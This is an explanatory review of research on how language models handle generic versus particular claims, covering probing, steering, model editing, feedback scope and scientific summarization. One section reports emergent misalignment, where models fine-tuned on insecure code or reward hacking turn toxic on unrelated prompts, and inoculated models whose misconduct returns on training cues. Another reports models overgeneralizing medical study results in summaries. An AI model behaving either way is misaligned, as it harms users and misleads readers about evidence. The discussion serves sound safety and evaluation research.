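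The network almost always treated proper nouns as particular, even "the iPhone" in a question about whether it was the first smartphone, where people took it to mean a kind of phone. It did better with common nouns, correctly treating "men" in "most men suck" as referring to a kind. It was much worse at telling whether a verb described a particular event, with a correlation of only 0.262 using ELMo's vectors. People also agreed less about events than about things, which limits how well any probe could do.

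Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017), in *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, compared names such as "Mozart" with concept words such as "composer". They used vectors learned from news text, with one fixed vector for each name or word. A classifier had to distinguish correct pairs, such as "Mozart, composer", from three types of wrong pair. The researchers compared it with a rule that looked only at capital letters and guessed when these didn't help. The scores are F-scores, which have a maximum of 1:

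| Wrong pair | Classifier using vectors | Capital letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Composer, Mozart | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mozart, O. Robertson | 0.94–0.97 | 0.80 |
| Mozart, garden | 0.77–0.79 | 0.67 |

A rule about capital letters distinguished individuals from concepts even better than the vectors did, so the near-perfect result in the first row is not strong evidence that the vectors separate the two. The vectors do contain more information than capitalization, since they did better than the rule on the other two tasks.

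A follow-up, *Instantiation* (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2018), removed every name and category in the test from the training data, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing which words are often categories. It also found that the vectors for the names of a category's members form a region of their own and that the category word's vector usually lies outside it, so the vector for "scientist" is not simply a typical scientist's vector.

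These fixed vectors cannot show whether a sentence is generic, because the vector for "lion" is the same in "the lion escaped yesterday from the zoo" and "the lion is a predatory cat". Researchers therefore need a model whose internal state for a word depends on the sentence around it.

### Generics and quantified claims in a current model

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) compares generics with quantified claims in models that accept both text and images. It repeats a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues, in which children and adults heard about a new property of bears and then judged whether a particular bear had it. People were most likely to say yes after "all bears", less likely after the generic, and least likely after "some bears".

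Of ten models, only the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL reliably recognized the objects in the images and understood "all" and "some". Many of the others tended to deny that all the blocks on a table were red even when all 20 were. The two Qwen models showed the same order as people, whether the question was about a bear in a picture or about "my bear".

This is some evidence that newer models distinguish "birds fly" from "all birds fly", which the 28 older models seemed not to do in the questions about Tweety. However, the researchers measured the probability of "yes", which can reveal smaller differences than a count of answers. They also didn't ask whether the conclusion followed deductively.

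The researchers then looked at the internal states of the larger model as it read single sentences about invented properties. They used two wordings for each type of claim:

- "all bears are daxable" and "every bear is daxable"
- "bears are daxable" and "a bear is daxable"
- "some bears are daxable" and "certain bears are daxable"

For each wording, they recorded the model's internal state at the end of 250 sentences, then reduced the states to the two dimensions along which they varied most. Sentences with similar meanings began to group together at layer 13 of 36, and the three meanings were furthest apart around layer 18. If the states reflected only the wording, the sentences should have formed six groups.

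The two generic wordings were close together even though one is plural and the other singular, so plural form can't explain their closeness. The grouping of "all" with "every" is less informative, because a model could represent the two words similarly without representing the whole claim. The two generics have no such pair of synonyms, but they might be close only because neither contains a quantifier. Padmanabhan and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether the grouping affects the model's answers.

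"Certain bears are daxable" is the closest of these sentences to a particular claim, but the word "certain" distinguishes it from the generic. By contrast, the generic claim "tigers are striped" and the particular claim "tigers are on the front lawn" have the same noun phrase.

### How models pass a property down from a kind

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether models' internal states affect their inferences from generics. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" They then searched for the part of the internal state that encodes whether the second category is a kind of the first.

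The researchers use pairs of questions, such as one about birds and robins and another about birds and orchids. They copy part of the model's internal state from the first question into the second and check whether the second answer changes from "no" to "yes". The relevant information may be spread over many numbers, so the method learns which combination of them to copy.

The method worked for 80% to 90% of new pairs of questions at the best positions in the four models, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because the method involves training, it might have learned to force any answer. To check this, the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view", and the method always did worse.

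Robins are birds, but they are also similar to birds in general, so the copied part could encode either fact. To separate the two, the researchers tested pairs in which category membership and similarity conflict. For example, by one measure based on human judgments, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are. On conflicting pairs chosen with this measure, the success rate fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. On those chosen with a measure based on word use, it fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The models therefore seem to rely on both category membership and similarity.

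*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) suggests why generic claims and claims about particular instances may be hard to separate. The researchers trained models on text about invented things that shared properties according to a hidden family tree. Afterwards, things from the same branch had more similar internal states, and in one model the researchers could reconstruct the whole tree from these similarities, which they couldn't do before the training. If shared properties make internal states similar, members of a category will usually have similar internal states too.

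A model that relied on similarity alone would have no basis for limiting a claim to one individual. Two lorches are very similar whether the claim is that lorches have purple feathers or that one lorch is muddy, so the model could wrongly extend the second claim to other lorches. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test whether models make this mistake, because they asked only about kinds, such as robins.

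### Steering judgments about generics

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* reports the most detailed steering experiment on generics. Its behavioral ratings showed that models mostly accept generics they judge accurate. The researchers steered the six small models along directions for six factors: prevalence, cue validity, characteristicness, strikingness, factuality and overreach (how far a sentence claims more than is warranted).

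The researchers first recorded each model's internal states as it processed the question about a factor for each of 582 generics from the web. They calculated each rating by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model was equally likely to answer 2 or 3, the rating would be 2.5.

They then used a regression to predict the internal states from the ratings of all six factors at once. The direction for prevalence, for example, shows how the state changes as rated prevalence rises while the other five ratings stay the same. An ordinary probe instead predicts the rating from the state. The regression suits steering because its directions show how the states differ, whereas a probe's weights also depend on how best to cancel noise.

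Next, they asked each model to rate how acceptable each of 200 generics was. At a single layer, they added a factor's direction to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, and measured the change in the rating. Each shift was half or all of the typical distance between an internal state and the average state. As a control, they shifted the state equally far in a random direction.

They made the change at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the question, before the model had processed the instructions about the answer scale. Most of the factors used the same scale as acceptability, from −3 to +3, so a direction could simply encode a high number just before the model answers.

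Large pushes can create states that never occur naturally, so the researchers also ran a swap test. For each generic in the bottom quarter for a factor, they changed the state's position along that factor's direction to match that of a random generic from the top quarter, and left the rest of the state unchanged. They did the reverse for generics in the top quarter. The score is the average change for generics moved up minus the average change for those moved down, so a score of 1.8 means a change of about 0.9 points in each direction.

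These are the results for two of the models, in points on the acceptability scale:

| Direction | Mistral 7B, push | Mistral 7B, swap | Gemma 2 9B, push | Gemma 2 9B, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +2.07 | +1.79 | +0.59 | +0.05 |
| Prevalence | +1.82 | +0.68 | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Cue validity | +1.81 | +0.58 | +0.59 | +0.06 |
| Characteristicness | +1.45 | +0.26 | +0.35 | +0.04 |
| Strikingness | +0.51 | +0.04 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
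| Overreach | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Random | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Pushing toward high overreach lowered the acceptability rating in all six models, as expected if the overreach direction encodes that a sentence claims too much. If the directions only encoded a tendency to give high numbers, the push would have raised the rating. The swap also lowered the rating in five of the six models.

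The regression separated the six factors from one another but not from acceptability. So the factuality direction might partly encode general approval of a sentence, and the overreach direction general disapproval.

The results for strikingness show why the swap test is useful. A large push along the strikingness direction clearly raised the ratings, but swaps barely changed them. The swap result fits the finding that whether a property is striking hardly affects whether models accept a generic. Factuality had the largest positive swap effect in five models, but its effect in Gemma was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers used the layer where pushing along factuality had the largest effect, which may have favored factuality over the other factors.

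All of these directions distinguish better generics from worse ones. The experiment included no claims about particular instances, so it can't show whether a model represents "tigers are striped" differently from "this tiger is striped". The overreach direction also doesn't show that a model treats generics as universal claims, because a sentence can be too strong without being about every member of a kind.

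### Testing generic against particular claims

No published study appears to have both probed and steered a current model on the difference between generic and particular claims. Such an experiment would need sentences that stop a probe from relying on superficial clues:

| Clue | Generic that breaks the usual pattern | Particular claim that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Generics are often plural | A tiger is striped | Tigers are on the front lawn |
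| Generics are often in the present tense | Mammoths had tusks | This tiger has stripes |
| Particular claims often contain names | The iPhone has a touchscreen | The lion escaped yesterday |

The training sentences should balance these clues so that none of them predicts the label. The researchers should also keep some constructions out of training. For example, a probe trained on plural generics and singular particular claims should still work on singular generics and plural particular claims.

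Collacciani and colleagues collected 324 sentences containing 60 nouns, each used at least once generically and at least once non-generically. A probe therefore can't succeed on these sentences just by learning which nouns usually occur in generics. The set is too small to train a good probe, but it could test one trained on other sentences.

The predicate is harder to control, since "is striped" suggests a generic claim and "is on the front lawn" suggests a particular one. One solution is to use the same sentence in different contexts. "The tiger is intelligent" could follow a passage about tigers as a species or one about a tiger in a cage. Both passages should mention the species and the cage, or the probe could detect the topic rather than the type of claim.

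*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) provides another useful control. The researchers tested their probes just before the word that made a sentence ungrammatical, at that word, and at the end of the sentence. A probe for generics should be unable to distinguish "the lion escaped" from "the lion is a predatory cat" at the word "lion", because the sentences are identical up to that point. If it succeeds there on a larger set of sentences, it must be using some other difference between them. The grammaticality probes also worked on types of error they hadn't been trained on, though less well, so a probe for generics might also do worse on new constructions.

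The next step would be to steer the model as it reads an ambiguous sentence about an invented animal, such as "the lorch has purple feathers", which could be about the species or about one lorch. Pushing the state toward the generic reading should make the model more likely to say that another lorch has purple feathers, and less likely to agree that perhaps only one lorch has them. Like overreach, the second question checks for a general tendency to answer "yes", which would raise agreement with both.

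The researchers should compare the results with those from pushing the internal states in a random direction and in a direction that separates plural from singular sentences. A swap test would show whether differences as large as those that occur naturally are enough to change the answers. The researchers should also try several layers, because information that affected the counting models' answers in the middle layers no longer did so in the last layer.

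## Experiments that change a model by training or editing

Researchers can also change what a model has learned about a kind and test it on members of that kind, or change what it has learned about one member and test it on the others. If a model stores generic and particular claims separately but connects them properly, it should apply a new fact about dogs to Labradors, but apply the fact that one Labrador is muddy only to that Labrador. These experiments provide evidence about how the model behaves after the change.

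### Redefining a kind or moving a member

Model editing changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining it on everything else. Early tests of model editing on kinds, from 2024, used models that are now old. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, introduced ConceptEdit, a test set that gives each of 452 concepts the definition of another concept. For example, "publisher" could be redefined as a very tall building. They asked the edited model whether a known instance of the original concept, such as Victoria University Press for "publisher", still belonged to the category.

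The edits changed definitions far more than memberships. After fine-tuning (brief further training) on the new definitions, Llama 2 7B predicted their words perfectly, but fewer than 1% of the memberships changed. ROME, a method that finds and rewrites weights involved in recalling a fact, changed about a third of the memberships. No method changed more than 36% of them on any of the four models.

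If a model gives the new definition but still counts Victoria University Press as a publisher, it may store concepts and instances separately, with no working connection between them, or fine-tuning may have taught it only which words follow "the definition of publisher is". However, putting the new definition in the prompt and leaving the weights alone changed at most 4% of Llama 2's memberships, so the problem was not limited to editing. The right answer is also debatable, because someone who reads that a publisher is a very tall building may conclude that the word has a second meaning and go on calling Victoria University Press a publisher in the usual sense.

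Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, avoided this problem by moving a member to a new category and leaving the categories as they were. If a cobra is a kind of dog, it should bark and play fetch. They made 976 such edits to Llama 2 7B and tested the properties with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. Nineteen people answered the same sort of questions after reading an instruction to imagine the change:

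| | Gives the new category | Right about properties that should change | Right about properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| New category stated in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | not tested | 86% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model called a cobra a dog but did no better than chance at inferring the cobra's new properties. After a ROME edit, it inferred some of these properties, although the edit never mentioned them. Stating the new category in the prompt worked only slightly better than ROME, so the gap between this model and people probably comes more from its weak reasoning about imaginary cases than from how an edit stores a fact.

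Newer editing methods disturb other facts less but do not reliably update the facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of three methods on 100 edits. The two newer ones, AlphaEdit and SUIT, kept all the facts on the test's preservation questions, whereas the older MEMIT kept only 7%. Facts that logically followed from the edit changed correctly in only 21% of cases with AlphaEdit and 26% with SUIT, compared with 19% with MEMIT.

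*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest successor to the 2024 studies, also found the opposite fault. Luo, Zhou and colleagues edited 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, at three levels of a hierarchy that ran from broad concepts to specific instances. Edits tended to spread too far and alter related facts that should have stayed the same. The paper contradicts itself on whether edits to kinds spread further than edits to instances, since its introduction attributes the problem to the higher levels and its results attribute it to the lower ones. It reports more clearly that edits to specific instances could reach nearly perfect accuracy with few examples, while edits to broad concepts levelled off at a lower accuracy.

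ConceptEdit was still in use in 2026, for instance in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026). *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an item a new parent category by steering the model's internal states, without changing its weights.

### Teaching new kinds

The effect of an edit about cobras depends partly on what the model already learned about cobras. Using invented kinds removes that influence. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) took a real hierarchy of 110 categories and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The training documents might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the test was whether the model would conclude that gruds are rony.

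Gemini 1.5 Flash drew such conclusions less well after fine-tuning on the documents than with them in its prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training documents gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else from what it had learned about the parent. It did poorly on these questions even with the documents in the prompt. Performance after fine-tuning improved a lot when the researchers had a model work out conclusions from the documents and added these to the training data. So the model could often apply what it learned about a kind to a subkind, but training on the premises did not reliably make it do so.

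Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models extend a property from one member of a category to another. They trained models on invented things arranged in a family tree. The training sentences gave a property to one thing, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", but never to its nearest relative, "ruper". The models still gave "ruper chubbles bragely" a higher probability than sentences that gave ruper a property from another branch of the tree. This difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties that defined the branches.

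The models therefore generalized from one case to others in the same category, much as people who hear that robins have an unfamiliar bone expect sparrows to have it too. The sentences didn't indicate whether chubbling bragely was a lasting trait or a passing state, so this generalization isn't a confusion of generic claims with claims about particular instances. The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize single facts faster and so need the categories less. The largest model they tested had only 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current models.

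In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) come closest to directly comparing generic and particular claims. They trained a very small model (68 million parameters) from scratch on simple children's stories, adding text about two invented kinds, valins, which were said to be poor, and pezzdens, which were said to be fast. The first version of the training data only repeated the generic claim, the second described individual members that had the property, the third described only exceptions, the fourth gave circumstances that made the property more or less likely, and the fifth mixed all of these.

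To score the result, they compared the probability of the key word with that of the model's most likely next word:

G = log p(key word) − log p(most likely word)

G is 0 when the key word is the model's top prediction and falls below 0 as the word becomes less likely. For example, "fast" should score highest after "airplanes with strong engines are", lower after "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are", lower still after "airplanes with broken engines are", and lowest after "slow airplanes are". The researchers counted how often each neighbouring pair was in the right order.

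The mixture did best overall, with 51% of pairs in the right order, against about 47% for the repeated generic, 45% for individual members and 41% for exceptions. Random scores would get about half the pairs right, so the separate comparisons are more informative than these totals. After training on the repeated generic, the model almost never gave "fast" a higher score when the context made speed more likely (3%). It passed the comparison between plain and "red" pezzdens 90% of the time, which Mun and colleagues take as a sign that it kept the default. But that comparison only requires "fast" to score at least about as high after "pezzdens are" as after "red pezzdens are", so a model that had memorized the sentence and never applied it to red pezzdens would also pass.

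Mun and colleagues report that training on exceptions alone largely erased the default. This is hardly an error, because a reader who meets only pezzdens that aren't fast has no reason to believe that pezzdens are fast, and would not even recognize them as exceptions. Training on the mixture worked better than training on any single type of text, which is better evidence, but the differences of a few points deserve little weight because there were only two invented kinds and a handful of test sentences for each.

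### Feedback that spreads to unrelated requests

When training changes a model's behaviour, researchers can also test how far the new behaviour extends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback that applies only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model that learns this properly should still use emojis in a birthday message.

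Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of training prompts. For the feedback that answers to specific Python questions should contain only code, the sets included these:

| Set | Example | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python. | Follow the feedback |
| Near-scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | Answer as before |
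| Out-of-scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Answer as before |

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing collection. The model being trained answers all of them. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, which gives a preferred answer y⁺ and an original answer y⁻ for each in-scope prompt x. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

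L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term, from a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), rewards the model for moving from the original answer toward the revised one:

L_DPO = −log σ( log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model during training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. The other two terms each have the form −log π(y|x), where y is the model's old answer, so they increase if that answer becomes less probable. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these terms contribute.

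Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They scored how much better the new answers followed the feedback on relevant prompts, up to 1, and how much the answers changed in that respect on prompts where the feedback didn't apply. The overall score is the average of the first number and one minus the second:

| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't | Overall |
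|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Training to imitate the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus old answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The scores in the middle column probably overstate the spread somewhat. They average the size of each change regardless of direction, so chance differences between two answers add up instead of cancelling out. But that can't explain why DPO scored 0.52 and C3PO only 0.15, since C3PO uses the same in-scope pairs and differs only in the two added terms.

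After DPO, the model seems to treat a limited rule as a general one, perhaps partly because the training data didn't show where the rule stops. The data contained only pairs of answers, not the feedback itself, and the new behaviour was right in every pair. Someone who repeatedly saw a user prefer bare code might reasonably guess that the user likes short answers to everything. The near-scope prompts supply the missing evidence about the rule's limits. But ambiguous training data can't be the whole explanation, because the model also overapplied the feedback when its prompt stated the rule and its limits.

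### From insecure code to general misconduct

Training a model on harmful examples can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then gave toxic and troubling answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

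Each training example is a particular case, one flawed answer to one request. The model's later behaviour changes as if the examples had shown something general about the assistant. This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose that one author in 100 is malicious in everything and one in 1,000 is malicious only when writing code, while the rest never write insecure code on purpose. If an author deliberately writes insecure code, the odds are ten to one that the author is malicious in everything. A thousand more samples of insecure code would not change those odds, because both types of author would write them. Only good behaviour outside coding would lower them.

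The educational control fits this account well. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show to a class, the flaws are not evidence about the character of whoever wrote it. A model that merely linked insecure code with bad behaviour should have become misaligned in this control too. This comparison resembles the muddy lorch test, since the code has the same flaws in both conditions and only the reason for them differs.

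Later work fits the account less well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, replicated the effect in 12 combinations of six models and four data sets, which contained insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts in the model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This average uses the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that internal states from before the training predicted where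 it would appear.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not take on an evil persona, since an instruction to be evil did not produce the same pattern of distance. This is evidence against a wholesale change of character, but the model could still be making a sensible inference, because bad medical advice is better evidence about an adviser's financial tips than about their poems.

They also put the same content into different formats, for example by turning a question about blood donation into a request for a function that returns the answer. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. If the model were drawing a conclusion from the content of the examples, the format should matter much less, because bad medical advice is just as bad when a function returns it.

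Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found emergent misalignment after training on harmless but unpopular tastes too, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model picks up malign intent from such answers. A taste in music is not evidence of malice, so this step from examples to a general cause is a poor one, even if it resembles the step from deliberately insecure code.

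### Asking for the behaviour during training

If the spread depends on what seems to explain the examples, supplying another explanation should reduce it. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then test the model without it. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompts included an instruction to capitalize instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

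The same method worked for emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced general misconduct after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd tastes. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned, so the instruction limited how far the effects of training spread.

Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise, arguing that training changes a model more when the model gives the example a low probability. For example, if a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 by default but 9 in 10 after the instruction, the surprisal falls from about 10 bits to 0.15, and training has little left to correct. If this explanation is right, the wording of the instruction should matter, and it did. A specific instruction about subtly flawed code worked, while a very similar one that mentioned writing code but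 no flaws did not.

A paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar result from training on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but learned almost none of the brevity. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), another team found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when a model learned by trial and error.

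But *Conditional misalignment* shows that inoculated models may behave well on standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contains cues from their training. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write insecure code" could bring back general misconduct, although that sentence was never in the training data and mentions only insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation instruction produced.

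Inoculation narrows the range of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour, but similarity to the training prompts still determines much of that range. The model therefore doesn't learn that the bad examples were special cases in the way a person would understand it. A person who knew that an actor had played a villain on request would not expect the actor to behave like one whenever someone mentioned the play.

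General statements learned in training seem to have less effect than an instruction attached to every example. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on synthetic documents, a common way to give a model new beliefs, could break the associations that make bad behaviour spread. The fine-tuning did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded).

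## How models report the results of particular studies

When a model summarizes a scientific study, it can turn a fact about a few cases into a claim about a kind without any further training. "The drug reduced pain in these patients" is a particular claim about one group at one time, whereas "The drug reduces pain" is a generic. A good trial can support the generic, but the generic doesn't follow from the particular claim. Only the generic justifies assuming by default that the next patient will feel less pain. Researchers have examined which kind of claim models write and how broadly models interpret each kind.

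### Nearly 5,000 summaries

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so all ten are now several generations old. The models summarized abstracts in 4,300 cases and full medical articles in the other 600. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet*, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other multidisciplinary journals.

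Two experts labelled each text as either restricted or generalized. A text counted as generalized if at least one statement of its results had any of these features:

| Feature | Restricted wording | Generalized wording |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Many children like sweets | Children like sweets |
| Present tense | Coffee did not cause extra heartbeats | Coffee does not cause extra heartbeats |
| Advice | The therapy helped patients with OCD | Doctors should recommend the therapy for OCD |

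In the abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, the conclusion was that either of two weekly doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and it added a claim about safety that wasn't in the conclusion.

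Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized to begin with. These are the shares of generalized summaries that the models wrote from the same 100 abstracts, with three different requests:

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
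| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The opposite change was rare. The six newer models turned a generalized abstract into a restricted summary at most 7% of the time.

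Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to be worse. The table mostly supports this within each family, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the two GPT models before it. However, the paper's main figures exaggerate the trend, because they cover both sets of journals for the older models but only the medical journals for the newer ones. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalized, so the figure for the non-medical journals must be 88 out of 100, which left the models little room to generalize further. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised that figure to 91, GPT-3.5 Turbo left it unchanged, and Claude 2 and Llama 2 lowered it slightly. The finding is therefore largely about medical abstracts, which are worded more cautiously than other scientific abstracts.

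The paper also recommends Claude for summarizing science, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This recommendation is better supported for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 than for Claude 3.7. Claude 3.7 doubled the share of generalized texts, from 20% to 40%, and was only one point better than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper counts among the models that overgeneralize. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual limit of 0.05, but neither met the paper's stricter limit of 0.025.

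### How much depends on tense

The label "generalized" covers three features, but tense alone seems to determine almost all of the labels. The researchers define a generic as a present-tense statement, so any summary that contains a generic also contains a present-tense statement. They published separate counts of each change for the older models, and in all eight combinations of model and request, the number of restricted abstracts that became generalized summaries equaled the number that changed from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the plain request, both numbers were 41.

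Past tense is a convention in top medical journals, so an author who writes "reduced" may be following house style. A model that changes this to "reduces" may be undoing the style without claiming more than the author believes.

The separate counts for generics are better evidence about the contrast between generic and particular claims. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 of 200 summaries where the abstract had none, and removed one in 17. For Llama 2 the numbers were 53 and 20, for GPT-3.5 Turbo 31 and 13, and for Claude 2 13 and 12. So three of the four older models drifted toward generics, but by less than the headline figures for the newer models would suggest. At most 5% of the older models' summaries contained unrequested advice.

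### Requests, randomness and human writers

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), although the researchers had expected that a request for accuracy might help. Asking the models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant. The comparison seems weak to me because the request mentioned inaccuracy but not generalizing. If a model rates "the drug reduces pain" as accurate, a request for accuracy shouldn't make it avoid that sentence, and *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* found that models mostly accept the generics they rate as accurate. That would explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse. Another possible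 explanation is length, since a longer summary has more chances to include a generalized statement and the analysis didn't account for this. The researchers also tested only one wording of the request, and Claude 3.5 improved with it, so it would be hasty to conclude that requests for accuracy backfire in general.

The models were not asked to keep the past tense or to specify which patients were studied. The results therefore show what models do when the request doesn't mention scope, but not whether they can preserve it when asked.

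Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable word each time. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at this setting than at 0.7.

The scoring rule may account for part of this. Suppose that a model gives "reduced" a probability of 0.6 and "reduces" a probability of 0.4 each time it states a result. At temperature 0 it always writes "reduced", so the summary is restricted. At 0.7 the probabilities become about 0.64 and 0.36. If the summary states three results and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one "reduces" is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%, and one is enough for the summary to count as generalized. In practice a model that has written "reduced" once will probably stay in the past tense, so the real effect should be smaller. Still, a model can get a high score even if it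 uses the past tense more often than generics.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did. On average, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.9 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', and this ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. Odds ratios make these differences look larger than ratios of shares would. For example, Llama 3.3's summaries of medical abstracts had an odds ratio of 39, although the share of generalized texts rose about 4.5-fold, from 20% to 89%.

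Specialists who write for other doctors are a demanding standard to compare models with. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might do worse. Many scientists also generalize as these models do, since 88 of 100 abstracts in the non-medical journals already had generalized conclusions.

### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

Researchers run a trial to learn what will happen to future patients. A large, well-designed trial may support the generic claim that "the drug reduces pain." A summary that reports only that the drug reduced pain in these patients may then omit what readers wanted to know. A few patients who feel no relief wouldn't make the generic claim false.

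Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They write that science needs generalizations, that readers want to know what a result means for them, and that their study didn't assess which generalizations the evidence supported. They compare summaries with the source text because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the original authors concluded, and those authors may have had reasons for not claiming more.

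That standard works for a reader who wants to know what a paper concludes, but showing that a summary is false or misleading would require experts to judge each new statement against the study's evidence. Some of the published examples would probably pass. One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after hip or knee surgery had more blood clots than patients who took enoxaparin, and Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing them. The dulaglutide summary would be less likely to pass, because readers can't tell from it that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

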